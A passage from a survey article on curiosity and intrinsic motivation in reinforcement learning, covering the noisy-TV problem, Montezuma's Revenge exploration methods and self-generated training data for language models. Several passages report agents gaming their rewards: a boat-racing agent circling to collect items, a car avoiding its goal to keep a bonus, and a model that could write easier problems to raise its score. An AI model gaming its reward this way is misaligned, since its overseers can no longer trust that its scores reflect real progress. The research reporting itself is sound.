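# Curiosity and Intrinsic Motivation: AI Systems That Generate Their Own Training Data

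## What it means for an agent to make its own learning signal

In artificial intelligence, intrinsic motivation is a family of methods that reward a system for exploring or learning, whether or not it succeeds at an assigned task. The term comes from psychology, where it refers to doing something because it is interesting; curiosity is the usual example. In a machine, interest is a score calculated from the system's own predictions, memory or rate of improvement, and training changes the system's behaviour to raise that score. Because the system's behaviour determines what it encounters, the way the score is calculated also determines what the system learns from. This is why a technique for playing difficult video games has become a possible source of training data for language models.

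### Actions, rewards and data

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step, an agent receives an observation, such as the picture on a game screen or the text of a question, and picks an action. Its environment then returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent picks actions using a rule called the policy, which is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward the agent can expect over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

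A program that learns to label photographs trains on a collection that people assembled beforehand, and its mistakes have no effect on which photograph comes next. A reinforcement learner learns from situations that its own policy led it into. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, treat the agent's history of interactions as a dataset and stress that the policy supplies its data. An agent that always turns left at the first corridor gathers plenty of data about the rooms on the left and none about the rooms on the right, and further training on the same data cannot fill the gap. The agent has to explore, which means acting to reach unfamiliar situations or gain information, and forgoing for the moment the reward it already knows how to get.

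### Why rare rewards defeat trial and error

The simplest way to explore is to act at random some of the time. This works if nearly every action is rewarded, but it fails badly if rewards are rare. In a game of 20 yes-or-no choices that gives one point if all 20 are right and nothing otherwise, a player who guesses wins with probability (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. After a million games, the chance that the player has never won is still better than one in three. Every game before the first win returns zero, so the player can't tell 19 right choices from none. With 40 choices, the odds of winning a game would fall to about one in a trillion. If the game instead marked each of the 20 choices immediately, a single game would reveal the whole sequence.

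The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* is the standard real example. The player moves between rooms, picks up keys and opens doors, but scores only on finding an object or reaching an exit. Aubret and colleagues explain that random play almost never gets that far, so it produces no reward to learn from. Language models have the same problem when they reason, even though earlier training on human text makes them far better than random guessers. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning. If one wrong step ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes a 20-step argument correctly about 36 percent of the time, and a 100-step argument about 0.6 percent of the time.

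Engineers can add smaller rewards along the way by hand, but this is difficult. To reward each step towards the exit of a maze correctly, they need to know the shortest path, which means they have already solved the maze. Hand-made rewards can also have unintended effects. Yang and colleagues describe a boat-racing game whose designers rewarded the agent for collecting items as well as for winning. The agent abandoned the race and circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly.

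### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

Game points are an extrinsic reward, a score that comes from outside the agent and belongs to a particular task. An intrinsic reward is a score the agent computes from its own predictions, memory or learning, without an outside task. Aubret and colleagues borrow an example from the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, in which one student does mathematics homework because it is interesting and another does it for the grade. A reward counts as intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information with one another, whatever they are about, and as extrinsic if it follows a fixed rule that ignores what the agent has experienced before. On this account, an animal that looks for food because it is hungry has an extrinsic motive, even though hunger arises in its body.

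Intrinsic rewards shrink as the agent gains experience. A jewel in a game gives the same reward on the hundredth visit as on the first, but by then a reward for novelty has shrunk to almost nothing, so the agent has a reason to go elsewhere. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, adds the condition that the reward must be computed only from what the agent observes during its lifetime, without hidden facts about its environment. People still write the formula for the reward, but they no longer have to define success for each new environment.

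Many systems use both kinds of reward at once, as a weighted sum r = α·r_int + β·r_ext. Setting β to zero leaves an agent that explores and does nothing else. Seven intrinsic signals recur in the literature:

| Signal | What earns the reward | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Something happens that the agent's world model, a learned model of what follows each action, failed to predict | Squared distance between the predicted and the actual next observation |
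| Novelty | The agent reaches a state it has seldom or never visited | 1/√N, where N is an estimate of past visits |
| Information gain | An observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works | Divergence between its beliefs before and after |
| Learning progress | The agent's predictions, or its performance on something, are improving | Rate of improvement |
| Influence over the environment | The choice of action makes a large and predictable difference to what happens next | Mutual information between action and next state |
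| Variety of skills | The agent's behaviours differ enough that the outcome gives away which one it was using | Log-probability of the skill, given the outcome |
| Learnability of self-set problems | The agent invents problems that a solver gets right sometimes, but not always | Highest at intermediate success rates |

Simple cases show how these signals differ. An agent that enters a new corridor and finds it exactly as its world model predicted gets a reward for novelty but none for prediction error. If it tosses a coin it has already tossed a thousand times, it gets little reward for novelty, but prediction error stays high because the next toss is as unpredictable as ever. An agent that seeks surprise may therefore keep tossing the coin forever, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. Information gain would have dropped to about zero long before the thousandth toss, because there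 is nothing left to learn about a fair coin.

An agent's influence over its environment is called empowerment, an idea that *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces to Klyubin and colleagues in 2005. Belikov writes it as H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when the agent's behaviour could take it from its present state s to many different next states S′. The second term, which is subtracted, is the uncertainty that remains when the action A is also known. In a grid world, an agent that chooses evenly among four moves, each leading to a different neighbouring cell, has 2 bits of influence, but it would have none if walls blocked every move.

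An agent that seeks control can keep flipping a switch with many settings indefinitely, because the switch offers a great deal of predictable control. Two agents can get stuck in a similar way by sending each other random messages and getting predictable replies, which earns both the maximum reward but achieves nothing useful. Belikov doubts that any change to the agent will fix this, and proposes environments in which every action uses energy, so that the agent must eventually leave the switch to recharge. This experiment is planned but has not yet been run.

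### The early history

Psychologists supplied the first theories of curiosity. Daniel Berlyne held that moderately novel things attract people most, and *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (Sun, Qian and Miao, 2022) adopts this view as a basis for measuring curiosity in machines. Computational work began with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed rewarding a controller whenever its world model's predictions failed to match reality, first in a 1990 dissertation and then in the conference paper *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). The controller would then seek out whatever the model predicted badly. As the model learned from those encounters, its errors would shrink, the reward would fall, and the controller would move on to something else. Schmidhuber called this last stage boredom.

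A follow-up, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991), acknowledged that this scheme fails wherever the world contains real randomness, because the model stays wrong there and the agent keeps receiving reward. It proposed rewarding changes in the reliability of the model's predictions instead, so that the controller seeks situations in which it expects the model to improve. Schmidhuber tested this in a two-dimensional world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. The system used four small neural networks, one to model the world, one to estimate that model's reliability, one to choose actions and one to evaluate them. The model's squared error, measured only on the deterministic reactions, fell up to ten times faster than under random search.

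"Up to" refers to the best case, and random search is a weak baseline because it spends much of its time on states where there is nothing to learn. The experiment also measured only how well the system had learned its environment, and did not test whether that knowledge was useful. But the paper already described curiosity as a way for a system to generate its own training examples, and Schmidhuber suggested that the principle would apply to any learner that has to select its examples.

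Roboticists took up the idea in the following decade. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, drew on child development to design a mechanism they named Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. By then the field had many proposals but little common vocabulary. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, argued that the psychological accounts were too vague to implement and in places inconsistent, and offered a typology of formulas instead. The survey *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* describes the typology's main division as between knowledge-based rewards, which depend on how well the agent can model its environment, and competence-based rewards, which depend on what the agent can do. Rewards for prediction error are knowledge-based. Much of the recent work on language models uses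 a competence-based reward, given for problems at the edge of a solver's ability.

### Why the idea has returned

For language models, the motive is the limited supply of human-written text, which they learn from first. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A token is a piece of text averaging about 0.8 English words. Based on trends in mid-2024, the paper projects with 80 percent confidence that developers will have used the whole stock by some point between 2026 and 2032. The date depends heavily on training choices, and would come sooner if developers used the same training budget to train smaller models on more text. The forecast covers only public text, so it leaves out images, video and private messages.

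In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that in mathematics, coding and science, strong models are close to the limit of what they can learn from human data. They add that a fixed method of generating synthetic data will not help for long because the model soon outgrows it, so the data has to improve as the model does. Their example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for formal mathematics, which started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking program.

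The essay is a manifesto and gives no measurements to support its claim that learning from human data is slowing. The rewards it favours, such as exam results, heart rates and the strength of a material, are also mostly extrinsic in the sense used here. Like the literature on curiosity, though, it argues that a learner's data should come from the learner's own actions.

Training tasks, like text, are in short supply. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are problems or simulated workplaces with some way of scoring what the model does. People currently build most of them. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain describe these environments as central to training leading models. They cite a September 2025 press report that the AI company Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. A model that could set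 itself useful tasks would reduce this cost.

### Rewards that a program can check

Most attempts to build such a model start from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which the company DeepSeek popularised with its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The policy is the language model, the observation is the question plus the model's output so far, and each action adds one token. The reward is zero until the answer is complete. Then an ordinary program, called a verifier, checks whether the answer is correct by comparing a number with the known solution or running the model's code against a set of tests.

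One common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model attempt each problem several times, then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, each score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. With eight attempts per problem, the scores will almost always differ on a problem the model solves half the time. On a problem it solves once in a hundred tries, about 92 percent of groups contain no success at all. A supply of problems at the right difficulty is therefore valuable, and the right difficulty changes as the model improves.

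This reward is entirely extrinsic as long as people write the problems. When the model writes them, it chooses its own tasks but an external verifier still checks its answers, so the reward is partly intrinsic and partly extrinsic. The verifier still limits what the model can be rewarded for. A program can check a sum or a proof but not the quality of an essay, and Yang and colleagues point out that a model rewarded only for its final answer may reach the right one through faulty reasoning.

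### How to judge self-made data

A rising intrinsic reward is weak evidence of progress, because the agent computes it. Belikov describes a reward that can rise with exploration under the current policy but may lead an agent that maximises it to settle in a few easily predicted states. A model that writes its own problems can likewise raise its success rate by writing easier ones. Performance on tasks the agent did not choose, such as a game level it has never seen or an exam set by people, is therefore the evidence that counts.

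Any gain has to be measured against a baseline. Beating random action, as in the 1991 experiment, shows that a signal gives the agent some guidance. To show that self-made data can replace human data, a system has to perform as well as the same model given an equal amount of training on problems written by people. Such comparisons are too rare, and Yang and colleagues found no study that tests the various intrinsic rewards for language models on a shared benchmark.

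The method is meant to provide an endless supply of data, so it matters how long its improvements last. A model that improves over the first hundred training steps may plateau soon afterwards, or decline in a way that doesn't show up in the training reward.

The amount of hidden human input is the hardest thing to establish. AlphaProof's hundred million proofs depended on a hundred thousand human ones and on a proof checker that people designed. A language model that invents exercises without being given any examples was already trained on a large part of the internet, including worked exercises. Smaller contributions are easy to miss in a write-up, such as the instructions that tell the model what sort of problem to invent, or a researcher's decision to stop a run before it deteriorates.

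## Curious agents in video games

Researchers ran the first large trials of curiosity in video games. Games suit this purpose because they keep score, so researchers can hide the score from an agent during training and check it afterwards to see whether curiosity led to useful behavior. These trials also showed the noisy-TV problem in practice. Most of this research dates from 2016 to 2021, but that problem remains unsolved.

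### Rewarding a failed prediction

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard modern design. The design keeps Schmidhuber's principle of rewarding an agent when its predictions fail, and adapts it to an agent that sees only the screen.

At each step, a neural network called the encoder turns the latest screens into a short list of numbers, or features. In this system 288 features stand for four small grey frames, which contain 7,056 pixels between them. The agent picks an action, and another network, the forward model, uses the current features and that action to predict the features of the next screen. When the next screen arrives, the encoder processes it too, and the agent receives a reward proportional to the squared distance between the prediction and the result:

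r = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ(s′) is the encoding of the next screen, φ̂(s′) is the forward model's prediction of it, and η is a constant that sets the scale. With only two features, if the model predicted (3, 1) and the actual encoding was (1, 2), the squared distance would be 2² + 1² = 5. The forward model then trains on what just happened, so the same event gives a smaller reward next time, and the policy trains to reach events that still give a reward.

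The encoder matters because much of what appears on a screen is irrelevant. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels would watch the tree indefinitely. The encoder also cannot learn just whatever features make prediction easiest, because it could then turn every screen into the same numbers, making prediction perfect and the reward zero.

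Their solution is to train the encoder on a prediction task. A network called the inverse model receives the features of two consecutive screens and predicts the action the agent took between them. Moving left shifts the whole view, so features that record the agent's position help with the prediction. The leaves don't help, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent them. The task also needs no human labels, because the system records its own actions.

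Pathak and colleagues tested the design in a nine-room maze from the shooting game *Doom*, where the agent earned one point only for finding a vest. From the farthest starting room, even a perfect player needs about 350 steps to reach it. Neither an agent without curiosity nor one whose curiosity worked on raw pixels ever found the vest from there. The agent with learned features achieved a perfect score in 66 percent of runs, presumably two out of three, since each method was run three times. From a nearer room, it kept a perfect score when white noise covered 40 percent of its view, while the pixel-based agent struggled.

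In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained on curiosity alone crossed more than 30 percent of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies along the way. It got no further because it couldn't jump a pit that requires a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. Every failed jump killed the agent, so it never received any signal that there was something beyond the pit.

A different failure appeared when the researchers moved the trained agent to the third level and continued its training there. The average distance it covered fell from 319 to 97.5. The agent had reached an obstacle it couldn't pass and could already predict everything up to that point, so its reward dropped almost to zero and its policy slowly degraded. A curious agent that can't find anything new to learn can thus lose skills it already has.

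### Fifty-four environments without a score

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) was a much larger trial of how far curiosity alone could take an agent. It covered 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two simulated robot tasks, a two-player version of *Pong* and two 3D mazes. The agents received neither the game score nor any signal that an episode had ended.

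Leaving out the end-of-episode signal prevents an agent from learning to play well merely because death cuts off its reward. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a player who survives longer breaks more of them. If death ends all reward, a reward of 1 for every step survived is therefore enough to produce a high score. Burda and colleagues let future rewards continue across deaths, treating death as an ordinary transition, in this case back to the opening screen. The agent can then learn nothing from a constant reward, since the total is the same whatever it does. *Anti-Concentrated Confidence Bonuses for Scalable Exploration* (2021), which tests another novelty bonus, also reports that constant or random rewards do not produce good play, even in games where surviving amounts to playing well.

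The study compared several ways of encoding the screen. Curiosity about raw pixels worked badly in every environment. Agents using features learned by guessing the action scored higher than random play in 75 percent of the Atari games. Agents using an untrained encoder with random weights did so in 70 percent, which surprised the researchers. A random encoder loses some information, but because it never changes, the forward model has a fixed target. Learned features can omit things that matter to the agent but that its actions do not immediately affect, such as an approaching enemy. However, they transferred better to new levels. After training on the first *Mario* level, agents with either kind of feature had a head start on the second, but only those with learned features had one on the third, where the colours change from day to night.

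These percentages include wins over random play by any margin. Some results were more impressive. With 2,048 copies of *Mario* running in parallel, the agent reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In two-player *Pong*, where a curious agent controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that the Atari emulator malfunctioned. But in some games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the agent scored worse than random play.

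### Did the game designers do the work?

The agent earns high scores even though its reward doesn't include points, which Burda and colleagues attribute to how games are designed. Designers want to keep curious humans playing, so they arrange each level as a kind of curriculum and tend to put points on the way to something new. In *Breakout*, clearing a brick earns points and leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict. If this explanation is right, curiosity should fail in games where seeking novelty doesn't lead to points. Burda and colleagues do say that in the games with worse-than-random scores, either points had little to do with exploration or the agent explored inefficiently. But they identified these games by their scores, so the failures don't independently test the explanation.

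Part of the result has a simpler explanation. Losing an Atari game sends the player back to an opening screen that the forward model has seen many times and predicts well. An agent rewarded for surprise will therefore learn to avoid dying, and in many games scoring mostly requires staying alive. This explanation holds however well or badly the level is designed, as long as failure leads somewhere familiar. Burda and colleagues noticed the effect themselves, and *Anti-Concentrated Confidence Bonuses for Scalable Exploration* shows that its own novelty bonus typically drops sharply when the agent dies.

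The results with simulated robots are also evidence that designers don't deserve all the credit. An ant-like robot on a bare track developed something close to walking, and an agent with a paddle and two balls learned to intercept and strike them. Nobody had built a sequence of levels for these agents, but the physics alone made moving and hitting less predictable than staying still.

The study did not test variations that would separate these explanations, such as the same games with the points moved to dull places or with deaths that lead somewhere new. The designers' influence remains a plausible reason why curiosity earns points, but the agents did not need it to acquire skills. Both explanations depend on features that other environments may lack, so success on Atari is weak evidence of what a curious agent would learn from something like a web browser.

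### The noisy-TV problem

A fair coin traps a surprise-seeking agent because the agent's forward model can't learn to predict the tosses. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, a forecast of p has an expected squared error of 0.25 + (p − 0.5)². The best forecast is 0.5, and its error is exactly 0.25 on every toss, however many tosses the model has seen.

A switch that always turns on a light earns the agent much less reward than the coin. If the model starts with the same forecast of 0.5 and each press halves the distance between its forecast and the truth, the squared errors are 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0156 and so on. Even an infinite number of presses earns a total of only one third. A thousand coin tosses earn 250, which the agent could match only by finding 750 new switches. Discounting future rewards doesn't remove the coin's advantage. With a discount factor of 0.99, tossing the coin for ever earns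 25, while the switch earns less than 0.34.

Each pixel of television static is as unpredictable as a coin flip. If 200 pixels flicker independently between black (0) and white (1) with equal probability, even the best possible forecast has a total squared error of 50 at every step.

Burda and colleagues built this thought experiment in one of their 3D mazes. Agents started in the room farthest from a goal that gave the only external reward. Only the agents with curiosity found the goal, and they usually learned to reach it every time. The team then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents reached the goal consistently after much longer training.

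Features learned by predicting the agent's action do not prevent this problem. They filter out moving leaves because the movement carries no information about what the agent did. But when the agent changes the picture by pressing the remote control, the change is strong evidence of that action, so training encourages the encoder to represent it.

No such trap appeared in the Atari games themselves in the large study. Soon afterwards, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) described one in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The game was run with sticky actions, a common test setting in which the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen settled at the boundary between two rooms and moved back and forth. Sticky actions made it impossible to predict whether the next step would take the agent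 across, so it kept making errors and earning rewards. This agent averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without any curiosity reward.

### Subtracting the noise

The most direct fix is to estimate how much of the error is irreducible and subtract it. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) gives the forward model two outputs: a forecast and an estimate of the variance around that forecast. The reward is the squared error minus the estimated variance. For the fair coin, a well-trained model estimates a variance of 0.25, so the reward is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

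The loss divides the squared error by the estimated variance, so a model could avoid the penalty for bad forecasts by overestimating the variance. To prevent this, the loss also adds the logarithm of the variance, which penalizes large estimates. In small grid worlds with four or six rooms, the resulting agents explored about as well as ordinary curious agents when there was no television. When there was a television that responded to the agent's actions, only these agents still explored much.

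This approach can mistake something the model is slow to learn for noise. With equal weights on its two terms, the loss is lowest when the variance estimate equals the current squared error, whatever caused that error. Once the estimate matches the error, the agent has no incentive to go back and collect the data that would have taught the model. Measuring reducible uncertainty directly would avoid this, but Mavor-Parker and colleagues note that doing so for complex observations is an unsolved problem.

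In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) ask what form a bonus must take so that an agent cannot exploit it. They model learning as a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which the agent's state includes everything it has observed so far. The value of a state can then include the value of what the agent knows. A bonus based on prediction error rewards the new observations an agent gets from watching static, even though they have no value because they won't help it earn more reward later.

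Their remedy is to choose a number φ that measures how good the agent's position and knowledge are, and to reward only changes in it:

F = γφ(h′) − φ(h)

where h is the history before a step and h′ the history after it. Ignoring the discount factor γ, if φ rises from 2 to 5 and falls back to 2, the agent gains 3 and then loses 3, so going round in circles earns nothing. Over a whole episode almost everything cancels, leaving only the final value of φ. If φ also has a ceiling and never falls during training, then at some point it must almost stop rising. From then on the bonus can't noticeably change which policy is best, and Lidayan and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises the combined reward will be close to optimal for the real task.

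They demonstrate this in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. When they rewarded the car for its distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. When they rewarded increases in the greatest distance reached so far, it learned to reach the goal sooner than without a bonus. Prediction-error curiosity does not fit this scheme as easily, so they propose splitting it into two parts. The first is the error of a fixed model, which encourages the agent to visit unfamiliar places. The second is the forward model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of examples, which the agent cannot raise indefinitely by watching television.

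Someone has to do this conversion by hand for each reward, and the experiments are small. The guarantee also covers only an external task. If curiosity is the agent's only reward, every policy is equally good by the theorem's standard, including one that only watches television. The theorem is therefore least useful for agents that gather data without a task, which are this field's main interest.

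### Montezuma's Revenge as a scoreboard

Some researchers worked on noise, but many more competed on a single game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. A player acting at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. By 2018, good learning algorithms could reach about 2,500 points without a special exploration method, while an average human scores 4,753.

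The first big advance came from counting visits. The usual novelty bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of past visits, but in a video game almost every screen is slightly different, so nearly every count would be zero or one. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaced the count with a pseudo-count. A statistical model assigns a probability to the current screen, trains on that screen once, and assigns a new probability. If the probability doubles, the screen was unfamiliar and the pseudo-count is 1. If it rises by only 10 percent, the pseudo-count is 10 and the bonus falls to about 0.32. The agent explored 15 rooms, with an average score of about 3,700 and a best of 6,600.

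Random network distillation, or RND, is simpler. It uses two networks that take the current screen as input. One has random weights that never change, and the other trains to reproduce its output. The bonus is the squared difference between their outputs. The trained network imitates the random one well only on familiar screens, so new screens earn a larger bonus. The task doesn't require predicting the future, and the correct output for a given screen never changes, so the doorway that trapped the agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* yields little bonus once both rooms are familiar.

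RND averaged 8,152 points, the first result above the human average without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal memory. The best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms. An agent rewarded by RND alone, with no access to the score, still found more than half of the rooms, and one such run found 21. Its score also rose, because it needed keys to open new rooms and keys earn points. This supports the idea that designers put points on the way to novelty. But the score did not stay high, because the agent had no reason to repeat an action that earned points once that action was familiar.

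Burda and colleagues also report RND's limits. It clearly outperformed the same learner without a bonus in three of six hard games. In *Pitfall!* it found no positive reward, while humans average 6,464. To finish the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to save two keys for the last two doors and leave easier doors closed, which the agent discovered rarely, and only by accident. Once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often started doing dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull or slipping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations are hard to reach and survive, so they remain rare in the agent's experience and keep earning the novelty bonus.

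Go-Explore, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps an archive of the places it has reached instead of using an intrinsic reward. It picks a place from the archive, favouring those it has seldom chosen, returns there by reloading a saved state of the game, and acts at random from that point. It adds any new place to the archive. This avoids a problem with novelty bonuses, which disappear as the agent collects them. An agent can use up the bonus at the entrance to an unexplored area, wander off, and have nothing to lead it back. A later stage trains a neural network to reproduce the best routes despite random disturbances. On Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points, and more than 650,000 when its creators added hand-written knowledge about the game.

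Go-Explore can reload a saved state only in a simulator, although a later version trained the agent to find its own way back. Go-Explore also has to decide when two screens show the same place, which it does by shrinking each screen to a tiny, coarse image. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) counts this shrinking step as built-in knowledge of the domain. The same paper calls RND the most popular exploration algorithm, but adds that nobody knows how fast its bonus falls with repeated visits.

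Agent57, which Badia, Piot and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020, combines RND with a second novelty bonus that resets every episode. It trains a family of policies ranging from highly exploratory to purely score-seeking, and learns which to use at each stage of training in each game. It was the first system to beat the standard human baseline in all 57 games of the Atari benchmark, after training on nearly 80 billion frames.

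| Method | Average score on *Montezuma's Revenge* |
|---|---|
| Curiosity about the next screen (2018) | 400 |
| Same learner, no bonus (2018) | 2,497 |
| Pseudo-counts (2016) | 3,700 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Random network distillation (2018) | 8,152 |
| Agent57 (2020) | about 9,350 |
| Go-Explore, no hand-written knowledge (2019) | more than 43,000 |

These scores come from different learning algorithms trained for very different amounts of time, so the table cannot show how much each exploration idea contributed. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) removed both differences in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*. They attached each bonus to the same strong learner, Rainbow, tuned it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and trained it for 200 million frames, about a tenth of what most of the RND experiments used. The old pseudo-counts scored about 5,000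 points, matching the newer bonuses.

The benefit of the bonuses did not carry over to other games. On five of six hard games, agents with a bonus did no better than agents that acted at random a small fraction of the time, and on *Gravitar* they did much worse. On easier games, pseudo-counts lowered the score in all but one case, and RND and prediction-error curiosity only matched occasional random action. A bonus changes what the agent is trying to maximise, which is a disadvantage when the points are easy to find anyway. Taïga and colleagues concluded that better learning algorithms, rather than better exploration, may have produced much of the apparent progress.

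Their test covered only about a dozen games, and it used the RND bonus without the techniques that had accompanied it, such as separate estimates of future points and future novelty. Longer training might also have favoured the bonuses. But *Principled Exploration via Optimistic Bootstrapping and Backward Induction* (2021) cites a follow-up by Taïga's team as finding that popular bonus methods performed worse than NoisyNet, which only adds random noise to the network's weights. Agent57 is consistent with this result, because it can switch to a policy that ignores novelty in games where novelty doesn't help.

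### Later methods and the state of the noise problem

No single method has replaced prediction-error curiosity in games. Novelty bonuses continued to improve on the hard Atari games, and *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) reports scores above human level on all eight of them. However, that evaluation left out sticky actions, the source of randomness that had trapped the earlier agent in a doorway. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that computes its bonus from the errors of a group of networks and beats an older method of the same family in all six Atari games tested. The paper also notes that it is hard to tell why an agent performs as it does in games this complex. Other researchers have applied novelty bonuses to language models, where the agent explores possible texts.

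*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) still calls noise an open problem, and its measurements support this. Hou and colleagues gave the car in Mountain Car an extra action that froze it in place and returned random observations, then measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each method covered. Curiosity with action-guessing features fell from 91 percent coverage without the noise to 13 percent with it. RND fell from 46 to 28 percent. The method that subtracts estimated variance, which was designed to resist noise, fell from 33 to 13 percent. Hou and colleagues' own method, which rewards learning progress, fell from 77 to 67 percent. It covered the most with noise, but four of the six other methods covered more without it.

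*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) returned to the idea of subtracting the noise. The agent's goal is to reduce its world model's error on every transition it has visited. To get the total improvement over a training run, take the error on each transition when the agent visits it, subtract the error that will remain at the end of training, and add up the differences. The remaining error is unknown in advance, so a separate network, the critic, learns to estimate it. The critic's task is easier than the world model's because it predicts only how large the error will be, not what will happen.

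Their test world is a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half always shows the same pattern of 200 black and white pixels, while each cell in the other half shows a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, Bhaskara and Wang measured the world model's error on the learnable half alone:

| What the agent earned reward for | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
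| RND, looking at the pixels | 6.84 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Fall in error after one training step | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random walk) | 2.35 |
| RND, looking at the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

A model that predicted uniform grey for every pixel would have an error of √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07. The agent that sought prediction errors therefore spent its training among random patterns and learned essentially nothing about the rest of its world. The two results for RND show that it resists noise only if its input excludes the noise. A static-filled screen is new every time, so an RND agent that sees the pixels gets stuck as badly as an agent that predicts them.

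The critic brought the error close to the ideal, but it improved on a random walk by only about a fifth. A random walk is hard to beat in this grid because there are no walls and the agent starts at the edge of the learnable half. Bhaskara and Wang have not tested the critic in a larger environment, so it is unknown whether it can distinguish noise from difficulty in a game, where the two look much more alike.

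Better estimates may not be enough. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) examines what happens if an agent maximises its curiosity reward perfectly. In its example, a machine has an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between inspecting the machine and playing with a display. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display switched off. The display shows random colours according to a rule the agent already knows. If the alarm rings, the agent will hear it whichever option it chose.

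Inspecting is strictly better for learning than playing. An agent that inspects can still imitate the display by tossing coins, since it knows the rule, but one that plays can never recover the answer it skipped, because an alarm that has not yet sounded could always sound later. Yet every policy that maximises surprise skips the inspection, whatever the discount factor, because the display supplies one bit of surprise at every other step forever, even though the agent's forecasts are already as good as they can be. Agents rewarded for rare observations also skip the inspection once they plan at least 64 steps ahead, and so do agents rewarded for influence over their environment.

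Subtracting the known randomness of the display would fix this example. But Viteri and colleagues show that rewards for gaining information can also fail, because several partial answers can earn more reward than one complete answer. They also identify rewards that avoid the problem, including total undiscounted information gain when the number of possible worlds is finite. Their proofs cover agents that maximise the reward exactly, which real agents seldom do. A real agent may pick up useful evidence while it is still learning to seek out the display.

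## Collecting skills and data before any task is given

Curiosity-driven training in video games produced a policy for one game, and that policy could get worse once the novelty reward ran out. Unsupervised reinforcement learning aims for more durable results. The agent first spends time in an environment with no task, and this phase succeeds if the agent can then learn later tasks with less training. It may carry over a set of behaviours, a world model, or just a log of everything that happened.

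### Behaviours that a second network can recognise

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced the best-known method for building a repertoire, DIAYN for short. At the start of each episode the program draws a number z at random, say from 1 to 8, and the policy receives this number along with every observation. The number means nothing at first. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the state the robot has reached and guesses which number the policy received. The agent earns more the better the guess:

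r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

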